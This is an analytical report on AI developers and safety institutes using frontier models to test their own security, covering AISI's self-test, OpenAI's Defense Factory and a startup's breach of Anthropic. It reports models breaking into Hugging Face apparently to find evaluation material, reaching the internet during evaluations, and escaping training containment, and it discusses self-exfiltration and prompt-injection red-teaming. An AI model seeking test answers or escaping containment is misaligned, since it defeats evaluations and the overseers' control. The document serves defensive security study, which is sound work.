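# Using frontier AI models to test the security of AI developers and safety institutes

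## What does it mean to turn a frontier model on the organisation that builds or tests it?

In AI security, self-testing is an organisation's use of AI models to search its own computer systems for weaknesses that an intruder could use. Some organisations with unusually sensitive systems began doing this during 2026. AI developers ran the frontier models they train (the most capable general AI models of their time) against their own code and servers, and at least one evaluator, a body that tests developers' models, ran such models against its own. The model usually works as an agent, which means it uses tools, such as a command line, over many steps and chooses each step based on the result of the last.

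The developers that come up most often are OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the GPT and Claude models. Among the evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI reports annual funding of £66 million and more than 100 technical staff, and developers let it examine leading models before release. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce. OpenAI signed voluntary agreements with both institutes, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). METR is a nonprofit that studies what AI agents can do and how they behave. It is one of four groups that OpenAI has allowed to assess its models and monitoring on site, under a scheme announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November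 2026). Irregular is a contract testing lab that works closely with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026).

### What there is to steal or alter

A developer's most obvious asset is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for its training and without the filters the developer puts on the public version. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, called the weights a developer's "crown jewels" because they are the product of large investments in data, algorithms and computing power.

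A developer can centralise model weights and guard the servers that hold them, but research know-how is harder to protect because it lives in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 routes by which an adversary could get a developer's unpublished techniques. These techniques are very valuable because better algorithms greatly reduce the need for computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, they halved the amount that a language model needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. The experts consulted for the paper thought that human spying and careless staff were among the most feasible routes for adversaries of every skill level. This limits self-testing, because an agent that probes servers will not detect an engineer revealing techniques at a conference.

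Evaluators, by contrast, hold test questions and answer keys, which they keep unpublished because a score means little if the developer or the model has seen the answers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that models undergoing a security evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find material about the test itself. Evaluators also hold results, sometimes for models the public has not heard of. A thief could sell those results or trade on them. Someone who secretly altered them might do more harm, because a dangerous model could then pass as safe and there would be no missing file to reveal the tampering.

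Evaluators also hold material that developers share in confidence. For its work on safeguards against biological misuse, AISI received prototypes of OpenAI's unreleased safeguard systems, model variants with certain guardrails removed, internal policy guidance, and the written reasoning of the models OpenAI uses as safety monitors. OpenAI says real attackers would have none of this, but anyone who broke into the institute would gain access to it. An evaluator that works with several developers may hold such material from each of them, and an intruder might find it easier to steal it from the evaluator than from each company separately.

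An evaluator's ordinary work makes its platform hard to defend. Researchers need somewhere to run untrusted code, a way to manage and audit their calls to model providers, and computers to host models, as AISI explains in introducing the public guide to its infrastructure. They run the riskier work in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what a model's actions can reach. Their data and unfinished experiments are on the same platform, and a rival or a foreign intelligence service could learn from those too. AISI describes its security engineers in a job advertisement as protecting "our people, partners, models, and data".

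### What a penetration test involves

Security staff have long used penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a system to find what needs fixing. The owner and the testers first agree on the scope, which covers the systems the testers may touch, how long they have, and what they must leave alone. The owner then gives permission, without which the same acts would usually be a crime. The two sides also agree on what access the testers start with. Testers may have only the access that anyone on the public internet has, or the owner may give them an ordinary employee's account, on the assumption that a real intruder will eventually get one.

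The testers then look for faults in the code and for misconfigurations, which are weaknesses in how a system is set up, such as a folder of confidential results that every member of staff can open. They often work in a staging environment, a separate copy of the live system that holds no real data, so that a clumsy test does not take the service down. They write a report on what they found, how serious it is and how to reproduce it. The owner fixes the weaknesses, and ideally someone checks that the fixes work.

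A July 2025 test of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, followed this sequence quite closely. CAISI had permission through its agreement with OpenAI, got early access to learn how the product worked, and later attacked the released version. Its team found two new vulnerabilities through which a sophisticated attacker could have impersonated a user on other websites. The team first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but after further analysis it built an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report. OpenAI says CAISI used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws, which makes this an early case of a model helping to test its maker's product.

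CAISI nearly dismissed a real weakness. The opposite mistake is a false positive, a reported weakness that is not real or cannot be exploited. People must spend time checking false positives, and an agent that reads code quickly can produce many of them.

How much of a penetration test can an agent now do? Most of the middle, going by OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing*, which describes the company's standing operation for finding and fixing its own vulnerabilities. The agents' work runs roughly as follows:

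- They compile an inventory of systems from cloud records and deployment settings, and link each exposed system to its code and its owner.
- They scan the code and explore possible attack paths, which yields a pool of candidate weaknesses.
- They try to reproduce each candidate in an isolated copy of the application. A weakness that an agent has only inferred from reading the code does not count as validated.
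- They route confirmed weaknesses to the team responsible, draft a repair, and test whether it closes the hole without breaking anything else.

People still review consequential changes and verify the fixes once they are live. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* similarly reports that staff remain responsible for high-impact decisions. OpenAI also expanded how much work the agents could do separately from how much they could change. In all of these accounts, people control scope and permission, which matters because a capable agent with a badly drawn scope can do damage faster than a human tester could.

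### Who tests whom

Published cases fall into four arrangements, which differ in who owns the target, who supplies the model and who has agreed to the test.

A developer can test itself with its own model. OpenAI did so in a company-wide sprint that involved more than 250 people and covered more than 100 service areas. The developer owns both the model and the systems being tested. It can use models that nobody outside the company has, and it can run them with reduced safeguards, meaning without the filters, instructions or monitoring that it uses for the public version. It also doesn't need permission from outsiders or have to tell them what it found.

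An evaluator can test its own security with developers' models. AISI ran several frontier models on a staging copy of its research platform and published the exercise in July 2026 as *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*. Unlike a developer testing itself, AISI was in the odd position of using tools supplied by the kind of companies whose models it exists to judge.

Sometimes the owner invites an outside firm to do the testing with AI. On 2 November 2026 OpenAI announced that researchers from Cathedral, a security startup, would work alongside OpenAI's staff in its next sprint, using OpenAI's models. It said outsiders bring different expertise and different ways of looking for weaknesses. OpenAI also lets approved security firms use its specialised models on behalf of other customers. OpenAI says the firm agrees the boundaries of each engagement with the customer and reviews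 the findings before anyone acts on them, and that the customer never gets direct access to the model. According to *Daybreak Red*, OpenAI's developer documentation for these models, even security professionals need separate approval to use the most advanced ones.

An outsider can also test a developer's systems without a specific invitation. Less than a week before OpenAI announced its partnership with Cathedral, news broke that the same startup had got into Anthropic's business systems. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the startup's agents got in through third-party software in under 12 hours. Cathedral acted under Anthropic's bug bounty, a standing public offer to reward anyone who reports a weakness and follows the published rules.

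Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about whether Cathedral met the conditions. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of *Washington Post* reporting, gives the fullest account. Cathedral reached meeting records, details of salaries and job offers, and staff chats about advanced AI models. Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said it was limited to parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems and did not reach model weights, AI system code or customers' conversations with Claude. It accused Cathedral of breaking some of the bounty's rules, not disclosing everything it had done inside, and overstating the findings' importance for national security. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum.

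Some details weaken the headline claim. Anthropic's spokesperson said that Cathedral had spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before it turned to the commercial tools, so the 12 hours presumably cover only the successful part of the attempt. Anthropic's monitoring had also flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Still, Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report at the newspaper's request and judged that the problem was significant and that Anthropic could have handled it better. The staff chats also matter more than they may seem to, given what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write about where research know-how resides, because an intruder who never reaches the weights can still take something valuable.

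### What self-testing is not

Two other activities have similar names. In one, a developer attacks a model to make it more robust. This tests the model's behaviour, and the developer fixes failures with more training, whereas self-testing looks for holes in an organisation's computers and accounts, which engineers have to close. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models with prompt injections, which are instructions planted to make a model act against its user's wishes. OpenAI trained the models under attack to resist at the same time. It then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. OpenAI does not give the public access to GPT-Red.

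The other activity is measuring a model's hacking ability. Irregular builds simulated networks and has models attack them. Irregular's *A Frontier Fortnight* lists several generations of GPT and Claude models among those it has evaluated. Someone deliberately put the weaknesses in these networks, so finding them doesn't make anyone safer. The test produces a score that helps a developer or a government judge how dangerous the model would be if malicious people used it.

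Newer tests are more realistic. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* has agents attack evaluation copies of real systems, such as a phone, a database or a deployed service. Every run starts from the same configuration with the same objective, so evaluators can compare models. A run might well expose a flaw worth fixing, but its purpose is to measure the model. Evaluations can also go wrong in ways that matter for self-testing. OpenAI disclosed separate 2026 incidents in which its models, running with reduced safeguards, reached the public internet during evaluations by AISI and Irregular.

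### The question

An organisation can use a frontier model to look for ways into the systems that hold its model weights or evaluation answer keys, and fix any weaknesses before an attacker finds them. But the model has to examine those systems to test them, so it may see the weights or answer keys that the test is meant to protect. Until the weaknesses are fixed, the findings would also show an attacker how to get in.

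Unlike ordinary security software, a frontier model used this way could also be an insider threat, the term security staff use for harm from someone or something that already has legitimate access. An agent that has a login, is good at breaking into systems and has been told to look for weaknesses fits that description closely. In the extreme case, it could attempt self-exfiltration, copying its own weights to a place its developer does not control. The seriousness of this risk depends on the model, what the organisation lets it access and who monitors it. An assessment of self-testing therefore needs to cover its gains, its risks and the conditions under which the gains justify the risks.

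## What did the UK AI Security Institute find when it tested its own research platform?

AISI published the account of its self-test on 7 July 2026. In a two-week sprint, its engineering, security and cyber teams used frontier models to find several real weaknesses in the research platform, and fixed them. One weakness, previously unknown to AISI, would have let a malicious user impersonate other users. The account is short but a good introduction to the gains from self-testing, because AISI tried three ways of using the models on the same target, gave prices, and reported what its alarms did not detect.

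### The target and the imagined intruder

The research platform runs on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The teams worked only in its staging environment, a copy of the platform where the agents could not read real data or interrupt anyone's work. AISI still writes of flaws in its "live systems" because the weaknesses they found applied equally to the live platform.

A copy of the platform reproduces its settings but not what researchers have left on the real one, such as a password in a notebook or a results folder shared too widely. Intruders often exploit such mistakes, which this exercise could not have found.

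The teams assumed an attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's access, meaning a command line on one of the machines that AISI's developers use. The attacker would try to gain rights that a researcher should not have, reach other researchers' data, or steal credentials such as passwords and keys.

AISI started its test from inside the platform, whereas Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends starting with the systems that an outsider can reach, according to Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*. The NCSC's advice probably suits most organisations. But AISI's staff run untrusted code as part of their jobs, so it makes sense for them to test whether the security barriers between researchers would hold. Because the test started inside, the results don't show how hard it would be to get the first account.

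### Three ways of using the models

In the simplest approach, the teams gave a commercially available coding agent the platform's private source code and asked it to act as a security reviewer. The agent only read the code, and this approach took the least human effort to set up.

AISI next put an autonomous agent into the staging environment with a researcher's access and told it to reach information that a researcher should not be able to read. This took extra work because engineers had to build it as a proper evaluation in Inspect, AISI's open-source toolkit for testing models. AISI designed Inspect for repeatable tests with detailed logs, so it can presumably run the same test again on later models.

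In the approach that took the most effort to set up, a security researcher directed a coding agent and approved each action before it ran. The researcher investigated the most promising leads by hand while the model continued to list others.

| Approach | Human effort to start | Noise | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading source code | Lowest | Highest, with many reports overstated or not exploitable | Many leads, which experienced engineers had to check |
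| Autonomous agent | Higher, because engineers had to build the evaluation | Lower | Firmer results, including the five-step attack described below |
| Human approving each action | Highest, because a security researcher had to take part throughout | Lower | Firmer results, including the same underlying misconfiguration |

Of the three approaches, reading source code produced the most reports that the model rated "high" or "critical", and it also took the most staff time.

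After the agent finished, an experienced engineer who knew the code reviewed its reports and found that many described problems that were less serious than the model had suggested or that no one could exploit in practice. Some were compromises that AISI's engineers had made on purpose. In other cases, a protection elsewhere in the code already dealt with the problem, and the model had not checked for it. AISI sometimes used a second model to filter the reports, but its engineers still had to compare the findings with the code and the running system.

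That work is slow and hard to delegate. A junior engineer can confirm that a setting looks dangerous, but it takes someone who has worked on the platform for a while to know that a colleague chose it for a reason, or that something in another file makes it harmless. So although the method needs almost no expertise to start, it takes up the time of the most expert staff.

The other two approaches have an advantage that AISI does not spell out. An agent working in a running system can check whether an attack works by trying it and seeing whether it can read the forbidden data. A successful attempt is evidence of the weakness, and most mistaken ideas fail before they reach an engineer. An agent that only reads code can't test its ideas this way. OpenAI addresses the same problem by not counting a weakness inferred from code until an agent has reproduced it.

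The NCSC's guidance explains why a long list of reports is worth little by itself. More than 40,000 software vulnerabilities received public identifiers in 2025, according to Digital Watch, while the US government's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use grew by only about 400. The NCSC tells organisations to prioritise vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit, and warns that finding vulnerabilities can leave an organisation worse off if it has no process for managing and fixing them.

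### A weakness that took five steps

The models found faults in the platform's access controls and infrastructure configuration, ways for a user to gain extra permissions, and weaknesses in its supply chain (the outside software and services it depends on). The most capable models combined several of these flaws and reached data they were not authorised to see.

The most serious published finding was a misconfiguration in how the platform kept its users apart. Both the autonomous agent and the researcher working with a model found it. An attacker could use it to get from an ordinary account to other users' work and data, without the victims clicking on anything or making any mistake. The attack required five independent steps in sequence. One model found it for under £150 in tokens, the fragments of text by which providers charge for model use. AISI spent less than £1,000 on tokens in the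 whole project.

The number of steps matters because a reviewer who looks at five small weaknesses one at a time might reasonably leave every one of them for later. The danger appears only when someone notices that they connect, which requires keeping much of the system in mind at once. AISI's engineers could follow the attack once they saw it, but they found it unintuitive and thought routine review would have been unlikely to find it.

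That judgement deserves some caution because the people who made it had already seen the answer. Still, the weakness existed, and their usual processes had not found it.

The £150 covers only a success by one model, and AISI does not report how many attempts by other models failed. The total of under £1,000 includes the failures, so it is a better starting point for another organisation's budget.

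### What the alarms noticed

AISI had given the staging environment the same detection systems as the live platform, so the exercise also tested those systems. A basic commercial alerting product did not flag any of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system, which combines scans of the cloud environment with a small sensor on each machine, correctly identified some of the agent's more aggressive behaviour as abnormal, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials and unexpected network traffic.

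This finding would have been worth publishing even if the models had found no weaknesses. An alarm that misses attacks affects every route an attacker could take, including those nobody has found yet, while repairing a misconfiguration closes only one. If an organisation had relied on the basic product, an agent could have been working towards other people's data without security staff seeing anything unusual, and they would have had no record to prompt a later investigation.

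The result may overstate how well the alarms work. AISI lists no instruction to stay hidden among the agent's goals, and a careful intruder would presumably trigger fewer alerts. AISI also doesn't report whether the advanced system flagged the successful five-step attack or only the clumsier attempts around it, or how quickly anyone would have responded. Response time matters because a warning that arrives after the data has been taken is useful mainly to investigators. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes this problem in a separate case later in July, when general security monitoring caught agents' unsanctioned actions on the internet only after the fact.

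### Where the money goes

AISI does not report staff hours, so any estimate of the full cost depends on assumptions. If an experienced engineer costs £500 a day in salary, pension and overheads (£110,000 over 220 working days), and six people gave half their time to the two-week sprint, the 30 person-days of work would have cost £15,000. Model tokens would bring the total to a little under £16,000, of which they would make up about 6%.

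The figure of six people is a guess, but the conclusion hardly depends on it. At £500 a day, the tokens would have cost more than the staff only if everyone's work added up to less than two days, and three teams took part over two weeks. Even at half that rate, the total would have had to be under four days.

At the same rate, checking false reports is expensive. In an invented example (AISI published no such count), the coding agent produces 60 alarming reports, an engineer needs an hour and a half to check each one, and six turn out to be real. The checking takes 90 hours, or 12 working days of seven and a half hours, and costs £6,000. That is £1,000 for each real weakness, before any repairs. Free tokens would make little difference to the total. Removing half of the 54 false reports before they reached the engineer would save £2,700.

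By comparison, £150 buys a little over two hours of the engineer's time. The engineer would have to work quickly to understand, confirm and write up a five-step attack in that time, even without fixing it.

Using the models costs little, but token costs alone are a poor basis for planning the exercise. The scarce resource is the attention of the few people who know the system well, and they usually have other jobs.

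### How much weight the exercise can bear

AISI tested one platform, its own, and reported the results itself. Its main claim is still plausible, because a security institute has little to gain from inventing a serious weakness in its own defences, and its engineers checked the findings against the running system. The claim that the weaknesses are now fixed is harder to assess, since AISI mentions no outside check.

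AISI does not name the models it used, which causes more difficulty. It had by then tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 and rated both highly at hacking, but it does not say whether it used either in this exercise. It also does not say whether the models ran with reduced safeguards, which it can sometimes arrange as a trusted tester. Another organisation that tried to repeat the exercise with a public version might find that the model refuses to help. Still, every model AISI used found something worth fixing, and AISI expects that almost any recent model would give defenders useful information.

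The most important thing missing is a comparison with people working alone. AISI could have given a good human penetration tester the same staging copy, the same starting access and the same two weeks. Without that comparison, the exercise shows that models found something AISI's ordinary processes had missed, but not that a skilled person would have missed it too, and "routine review" is a fairly low standard. The lack of a false-positive count similarly weakens the comparison between the three approaches. "Many" of the source-code reports were overstated or not exploitable, but that could mean half or nine-tenths, which imply very different staff costs.

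Less than three weeks before publishing these results, AISI released a public guide to the platform and suggested that other evaluators use it as a reference for building their own. AISI does not say whether the five-step weakness came from anything in the published design, which would matter to any evaluator that had copied it.

The results are already somewhat old, because models have improved a good deal since July. AISI noted then that larger token budgets might uncover more. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported on 2 December that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest cyber range AISI has built. A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model has to link many steps into a full attack, and AISI compares the five-step attack on its own platform to the skills these ranges test. A model from December would therefore probably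 find more than the models in the sprint. AISI plans to repeat the exercise as models change, but its list of posts up to late October doesn't mention a second round.

### The same lesson across nine government bodies

AISI's account refers to a similar case study, *When AI Leaves the Lab*, published on 12 June 2026 by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and AISI's parent department. It describes a month of weekly hackathons at which staff from nine government organisations worked with AISI and NCSC specialists, using frontier models to scan the organisations' public code.

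The participants recorded 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens. That is about £32 per finding, or £1,400 per organisation, close to what AISI spent. Some of the weaknesses were already known and covered by other protections, while others were new. The worst could have let an outsider get past a login, see data or run code on a government service. The organisations fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

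At the day rate assumed earlier, £32 pays for about half an hour of an engineer's time. If a finding takes longer than that to check, the checking costs more than the model did. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre similarly reported that agents produced candidate findings far faster than people could validate them. Confirmed weaknesses then joined the existing queue for repairs.

But its teams worked harder than AISI had on making source-code reading less noisy. One team passed each repository, a store of code for one project, through six agents in turn, each of which read and challenged the previous agent's work. In one case, an agent downgraded a finding after establishing that a backup mechanism was in place, the kind of cross-check AISI's coding agent had failed to make. Another team ran conventional scanning software first, then had models treat the output as leads, look for ways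 to combine them, and confirm which were viable. A third department wrote five reusable sets of instructions so that Claude would examine every repository in the same way, whoever was operating it.

This suggests that AISI's poor experience with source code was partly due to its quick approach. Better preparation can remove some of the bad reports before they reach an engineer, but an engineer is still needed. In the team with six agents, a person checked every line, confirmed that the service was exposed, and dealt with the false positives.

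The two accounts seem to disagree about how much the choice of model matters. The Coordination Centre concluded that it matters less than how people use the model, and that many models at or near the frontier perform comparably when they scan code. At AISI, the models that linked several flaws into a working attack were the most capable ones. Both findings can be true, because recognising a single flaw in a file is easier than seeing how five flaws fit together. An evaluator that wants to know whether an intruder could reach other people's data should probably pay for the more capable model.

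The code in the government exercise had already passed what the Coordination Centre calls "extensive prepublication scrutiny", so it was easy to share with model providers. Deciding to share an evaluator's private code would be much harder. The earlier scrutiny also means that critical weaknesses had survived a review, which is in one respect better evidence than the opinion of AISI's engineers. However, reviewers checking code for publication may look mainly for leaked passwords, not for ways to attack the service.

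The two studies shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other, because AISI helped with both. The Coordination Centre also doesn't say how many candidate findings its teams discarded.

The government has nevertheless decided to do much more of this testing. *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* (Chapman, 2026) describes two pilots, called Project Dromos, which appear to include or continue the earlier work. They produced 1,352 findings in 548 repositories across 18 departments, and the government says it has fixed all the critical ones. It has set aside another £24 million to expand the programme. That is more than 1,800 times the token bill from the nine-organisation exercise, so most of it will presumably go on the people and systems needed to check findings and fix the flaws. The government has not published a breakdown of the 1,352 findings by severity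 or department. Given how AISI's "critical" reports fared when an engineer read them, readers can infer little from the total alone about how exposed those departments were.

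## What have AI developers gained by turning their models on their own systems?

Most of the evidence that developers have gained from self-testing comes from OpenAI, because Anthropic and Google give no comparable figures for their claims about their own systems. OpenAI published five percentages but no total, while the British government published only a total for Project Dromos.

### The sprint

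OpenAI's effort began with a company-wide sprint, which it called an internal "code red". Security, product and research staff worked together across hundreds of systems, and OpenAI prioritized the work over everything except critical business operations. On the first day, at least 250 participants closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues.

The models were probably not the main reason for that number. On the first day, OpenAI was still mapping its systems and collecting its existing findings into one shared backlog, while teams repaired urgent problems. Many of the 53 were therefore probably weaknesses that had already been reported but not fixed. Closing them made OpenAI safer, but much of the credit may belong to the decision to stop other work.

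If all 250 people worked that day, they closed about one issue for every five people. A company that told 250 capable people to drop their other work and fix security holes would close a fair number without AI. OpenAI doesn't report how many issues its teams closed in an ordinary week before the sprint, or how long each one took, so readers can't work out how much AI contributed.

The sprint grew into an ongoing operation that OpenAI calls the Defense Factory. OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook*, a slide deck for other companies, describes a six-week version. In it, leaders pause lower-priority projects and name someone accountable. Some teams start urgent repairs immediately while others build the inventory and test environments.

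### The defensive loop

The Defense Factory repeats five steps: inventory, discovery, validation, ownership and repair. At every step, the agents read and add to a shared file of context about each system, so later passes can concentrate on what has changed.

The inventory comes first because nobody can test a server that isn't listed. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped build it. The agents also record gaps, such as an exposed service with no known owner.

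To look for vulnerabilities, the agents use the inventory, the source code, the company's security policy and a threat model, which is a written account of who might attack and how. OpenAI combines what they find with existing vulnerability reports, so a "finding" in its statistics may have come from a person or an ordinary scanner. The percentages therefore describe how well the whole operation sorts findings, whatever their source.

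The agents sorted findings badly at first. Their severity labels were too broad and varied with the wording of the instructions, a problem familiar to AISI's engineers. OpenAI fixed the wording of its severity guide, recorded what human reviewers would have decided and why, and tested the agents repeatedly. It also paused sending findings to teams because too many were duplicates.

To validate a weakness, OpenAI creates a fresh, isolated copy of the application for each run, then discards it so that one test can't affect the next. Building these copies turned out to be the bottleneck. Each copy needs the right code, settings and supporting services, and if any of these is missing, the attack fails for reasons unrelated to security. OpenAI started with a selection of services that it could run repeatedly and dealt with the missing components until it could distinguish between a weakness that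 did not reproduce and a test that had not run properly.

A confirmed vulnerability stays open while its report sits with the wrong team. To find the right team, OpenAI at first relied on people who happened to know whom to ask. It then turned that knowledge into records that agents could use, and left the ambiguous cases to people.

In the last step, Codex writes the repair, and OpenAI says it wrote all the fixes in this work. Follow-up checks found that engineers had merged some patches into the shared code, but the repaired version was not yet running on every machine. An issue tracker might have shown those vulnerabilities as closed.

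OpenAI responded by checking more fixes after deployment. It has not let agents automatically reopen an issue when a check fails, because the failure may only mean that deployment is slow. Retesting after deployment seems to be the least finished part of the loop. OpenAI says the Defense Factory provides independent retesting, but in describing the workflow it calls the software that would do this "proposed".

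People still make many of the decisions. They review consequential changes, verify fixes, approve what goes into the issue tracker, authorise deployment and spot-check the agents' priorities. OpenAI began with small batches and human review, then removed manual steps as it came to trust the results, so staff moved from doing the work towards setting limits and handling exceptions.

How useful that review is will depend on the number of patches, since a reviewer who sees hundreds of good ones in a row may stop reading them closely. Help Net Security reported that AI systems now triage almost all of OpenAI's initial security alerts before an analyst looks at them, so staff also see fewer raw alerts than they used to.

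### The percentages applied to 1,000 findings

OpenAI identified 37% of findings as duplicates and reproduced 19.5% when it ran them. After that validation, the false-positive rate was 0.81%. Teams accepted 90.6% of ownership assignments, and OpenAI rolled back 0.53% of fixes.

OpenAI doesn't say what each figure is a percentage of. The simplest assumption is that each rate applies to the findings that passed the previous stage. It is equally consistent with OpenAI's wording that the 19.5% refers to all findings, including duplicates. The table shows the results under both readings for a hypothetical batch of 1,000 findings.

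| Stage | Published rate | Each rate applied to what is left | 19.5% applied to all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates removed | 37% | 370, leaving 630 | 370, leaving 630 |
| Reproduced when run | 19.5% | 123 | 195 |
| False positives among the reproduced | 0.81% | 1 | 1 or 2 |
| Ownership assignments accepted | 90.6% | 111 of 123 | 177 of 195 |
| Fixes rolled back | 0.53% | 0 or 1 | 1 |

On either reading, the list shrinks from 1,000 findings to between 120 and 200, nearly all of them real. AISI's engineers had to do this filtering by hand, and the invented example in the last section assumed that each report took an hour and a half. At that rate, checking 123 findings instead of 1,000 saves about 1,300 hours, or 175 working days. The saving is smaller in practice because somebody has to build and maintain the test copies, and OpenAI gives no figure for that work.

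Testing each attack in a running copy of the system removes most mistaken findings, because those attacks fail, and this makes the 0.81% less surprising. The remaining errors are presumably cases where the copy differed from the live system, or where the behaviour was harmless or intended. The result is good evidence that running the attack filters out mistaken findings, as AISI's less formal results also suggested.

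It doesn't show what the process misses. In the first reading, 507 findings are neither duplicates nor reproduced. Some are wrong. Others may be real weaknesses that the agent wasn't skilful enough to exploit, or that depend on something missing from the copy. If only 5% of the 507 were real, about 25 weaknesses would remain, compared with the 122 the process confirmed. OpenAI sensibly keeps disproven and inconclusive results on record with the finding, but it doesn't report how many of each there are.

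OpenAI could run only selected services at first, and the 19.5% might cover only findings in those services. If they accounted for half of the 630 findings, the agents would have reproduced 61 and never properly tested the other 315.

The 0.53% rollback rate suggests that Codex's patches rarely disrupt a service, but it doesn't measure whether they work. Engineers usually withdraw a patch because it breaks something that people notice, so a patch that breaks nothing but fails to fix the vulnerability would stay in place and count as a success. To show whether the patches work, OpenAI would need to publish the results of its retests after deployment.

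### The seller's interest

OpenAI sells the tools that it credits with these results. Its account of the Defense Factory ends by inviting readers to apply for its cyber models, install its security plugin and, if they are already customers, talk to their account team. PC Gamer mocked an earlier set of OpenAI's recommendations for the same reason, since much of the advice was to use an AI agent such as Codex. The magazine noted that OpenAI also said "another capable" tool would do.

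Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws* reported OpenAI's totals for Codex Security, the product version of this work. Codex Security had scanned more than 30 million code changes across 30,000 codebases, and over 500,000 findings were logged as fixed, or about 17 per codebase. A log entry is weak evidence of a fix, though, and OpenAI itself warns in its description of the Defense Factory that accepted work and movement in an issue tracker do not prove one.

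The playbook rightly advises customers to measure human effort and cost, and to check whether deployed fixes close exposures faster. OpenAI has published neither result for its own sprint, although its president, Greg Brockman, has asked AI developers and other companies to share validated findings, fixes and playbooks with one another.

Developers have decent reasons for withholding some of this information. A count of weaknesses by system would show attackers where to look, particularly before merged patches had reached every machine. A bare total could also mislead, because a company that scans more will find more. Nor would a high total be an achievement in itself if, as OpenAI argued in June, the bottleneck has moved from finding vulnerabilities to patching them and reports alone protect nobody.

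But none of these reasons prevents OpenAI from giving the denominators, or the number of verified fixes across the whole company. A rate of 37% would mean something very different for 200 findings than for 20,000, and an attacker couldn't use either total to locate a vulnerability.

OpenAI also reports problems that an advertisement would normally leave out, such as the unreliable severity labels, the pause in routing and the patches that had not reached every machine. Anyone setting up a similar operation would probably learn more from these than from the percentages. OpenAI has its own reasons to want secure systems, especially after its models broke into Hugging Face, and it may well believe everything it has published. Outsiders can't yet check its account, although researchers from Cathedral are due to join the next sprint.

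### Testing the isolation of training systems

OpenAI has also used its models to test whether its training systems can contain them. Unlike in the sprint, the imagined intruder is a model still in training, which might reach the internet or another part of the company's network when it shouldn't.

OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had paused some reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks that summer while it strengthened its research environments and attacked them to look for weaknesses. It was also investing in automation so that its models could continuously run simulated attacks on the boundaries of these environments. OpenAI expected models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. It admitted that the stronger protections had added great cost and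 delay to its research.

Kahn reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) that the upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face break-in had proved insufficient. On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet.

This failure is relevant to the value of self-testing because OpenAI's models had been searching its systems for configuration errors, among other things, since at least August. It isn't clear whether that search covered the environment where the error was. OpenAI had also designed its new network controls so that one compromised workload or service could not alone open a route to the internet, yet in September a single error opened one. Many workloads had not yet moved to the new controls in August, and this may have been one of them. The incident shows that a company can announce continuous testing and still have an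 opening that its own model finds first, but it doesn't show that the method fails.

OpenAI then paused training, evaluations and any use of its most capable models with tools, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Work would resume only after the company had validated its fixes and completed further adversarial testing. OpenAI would not resume training the model involved and planned a new training run with additional alignment improvements.

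OpenAI used its strongest models to test its own systems, as it explained on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Teams of agents tried to reach the live internet, cross internal security boundaries and communicate between environments that were supposed to be separate. They used hundreds of billions of tokens, according to DIGIT's *OpenAI report reveals how AI models escape security controls* (2026). The agents had explicit instructions to look for flaws, and some had source code and technical documents.

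The agents found previously unknown flaws in several parts of the isolation, and OpenAI says it has fixed them. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, eleven days after the incident, with internet access blocked.

Finding these flaws is better evidence of a gain than the 53 issues closed on the first day of the sprint, because the flaws were new to OpenAI and were the kind a model in training might find for itself. OpenAI also made the test of its systems more demanding by giving some agents the source code instead of leaving them to work everything out from inside.

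Other organisations also benefited. OpenAI worked with the maintainers of several open-source isolation tools to address what the agents had found. The exercise also revealed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying fault in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They released one after OpenAI told them about the problem.

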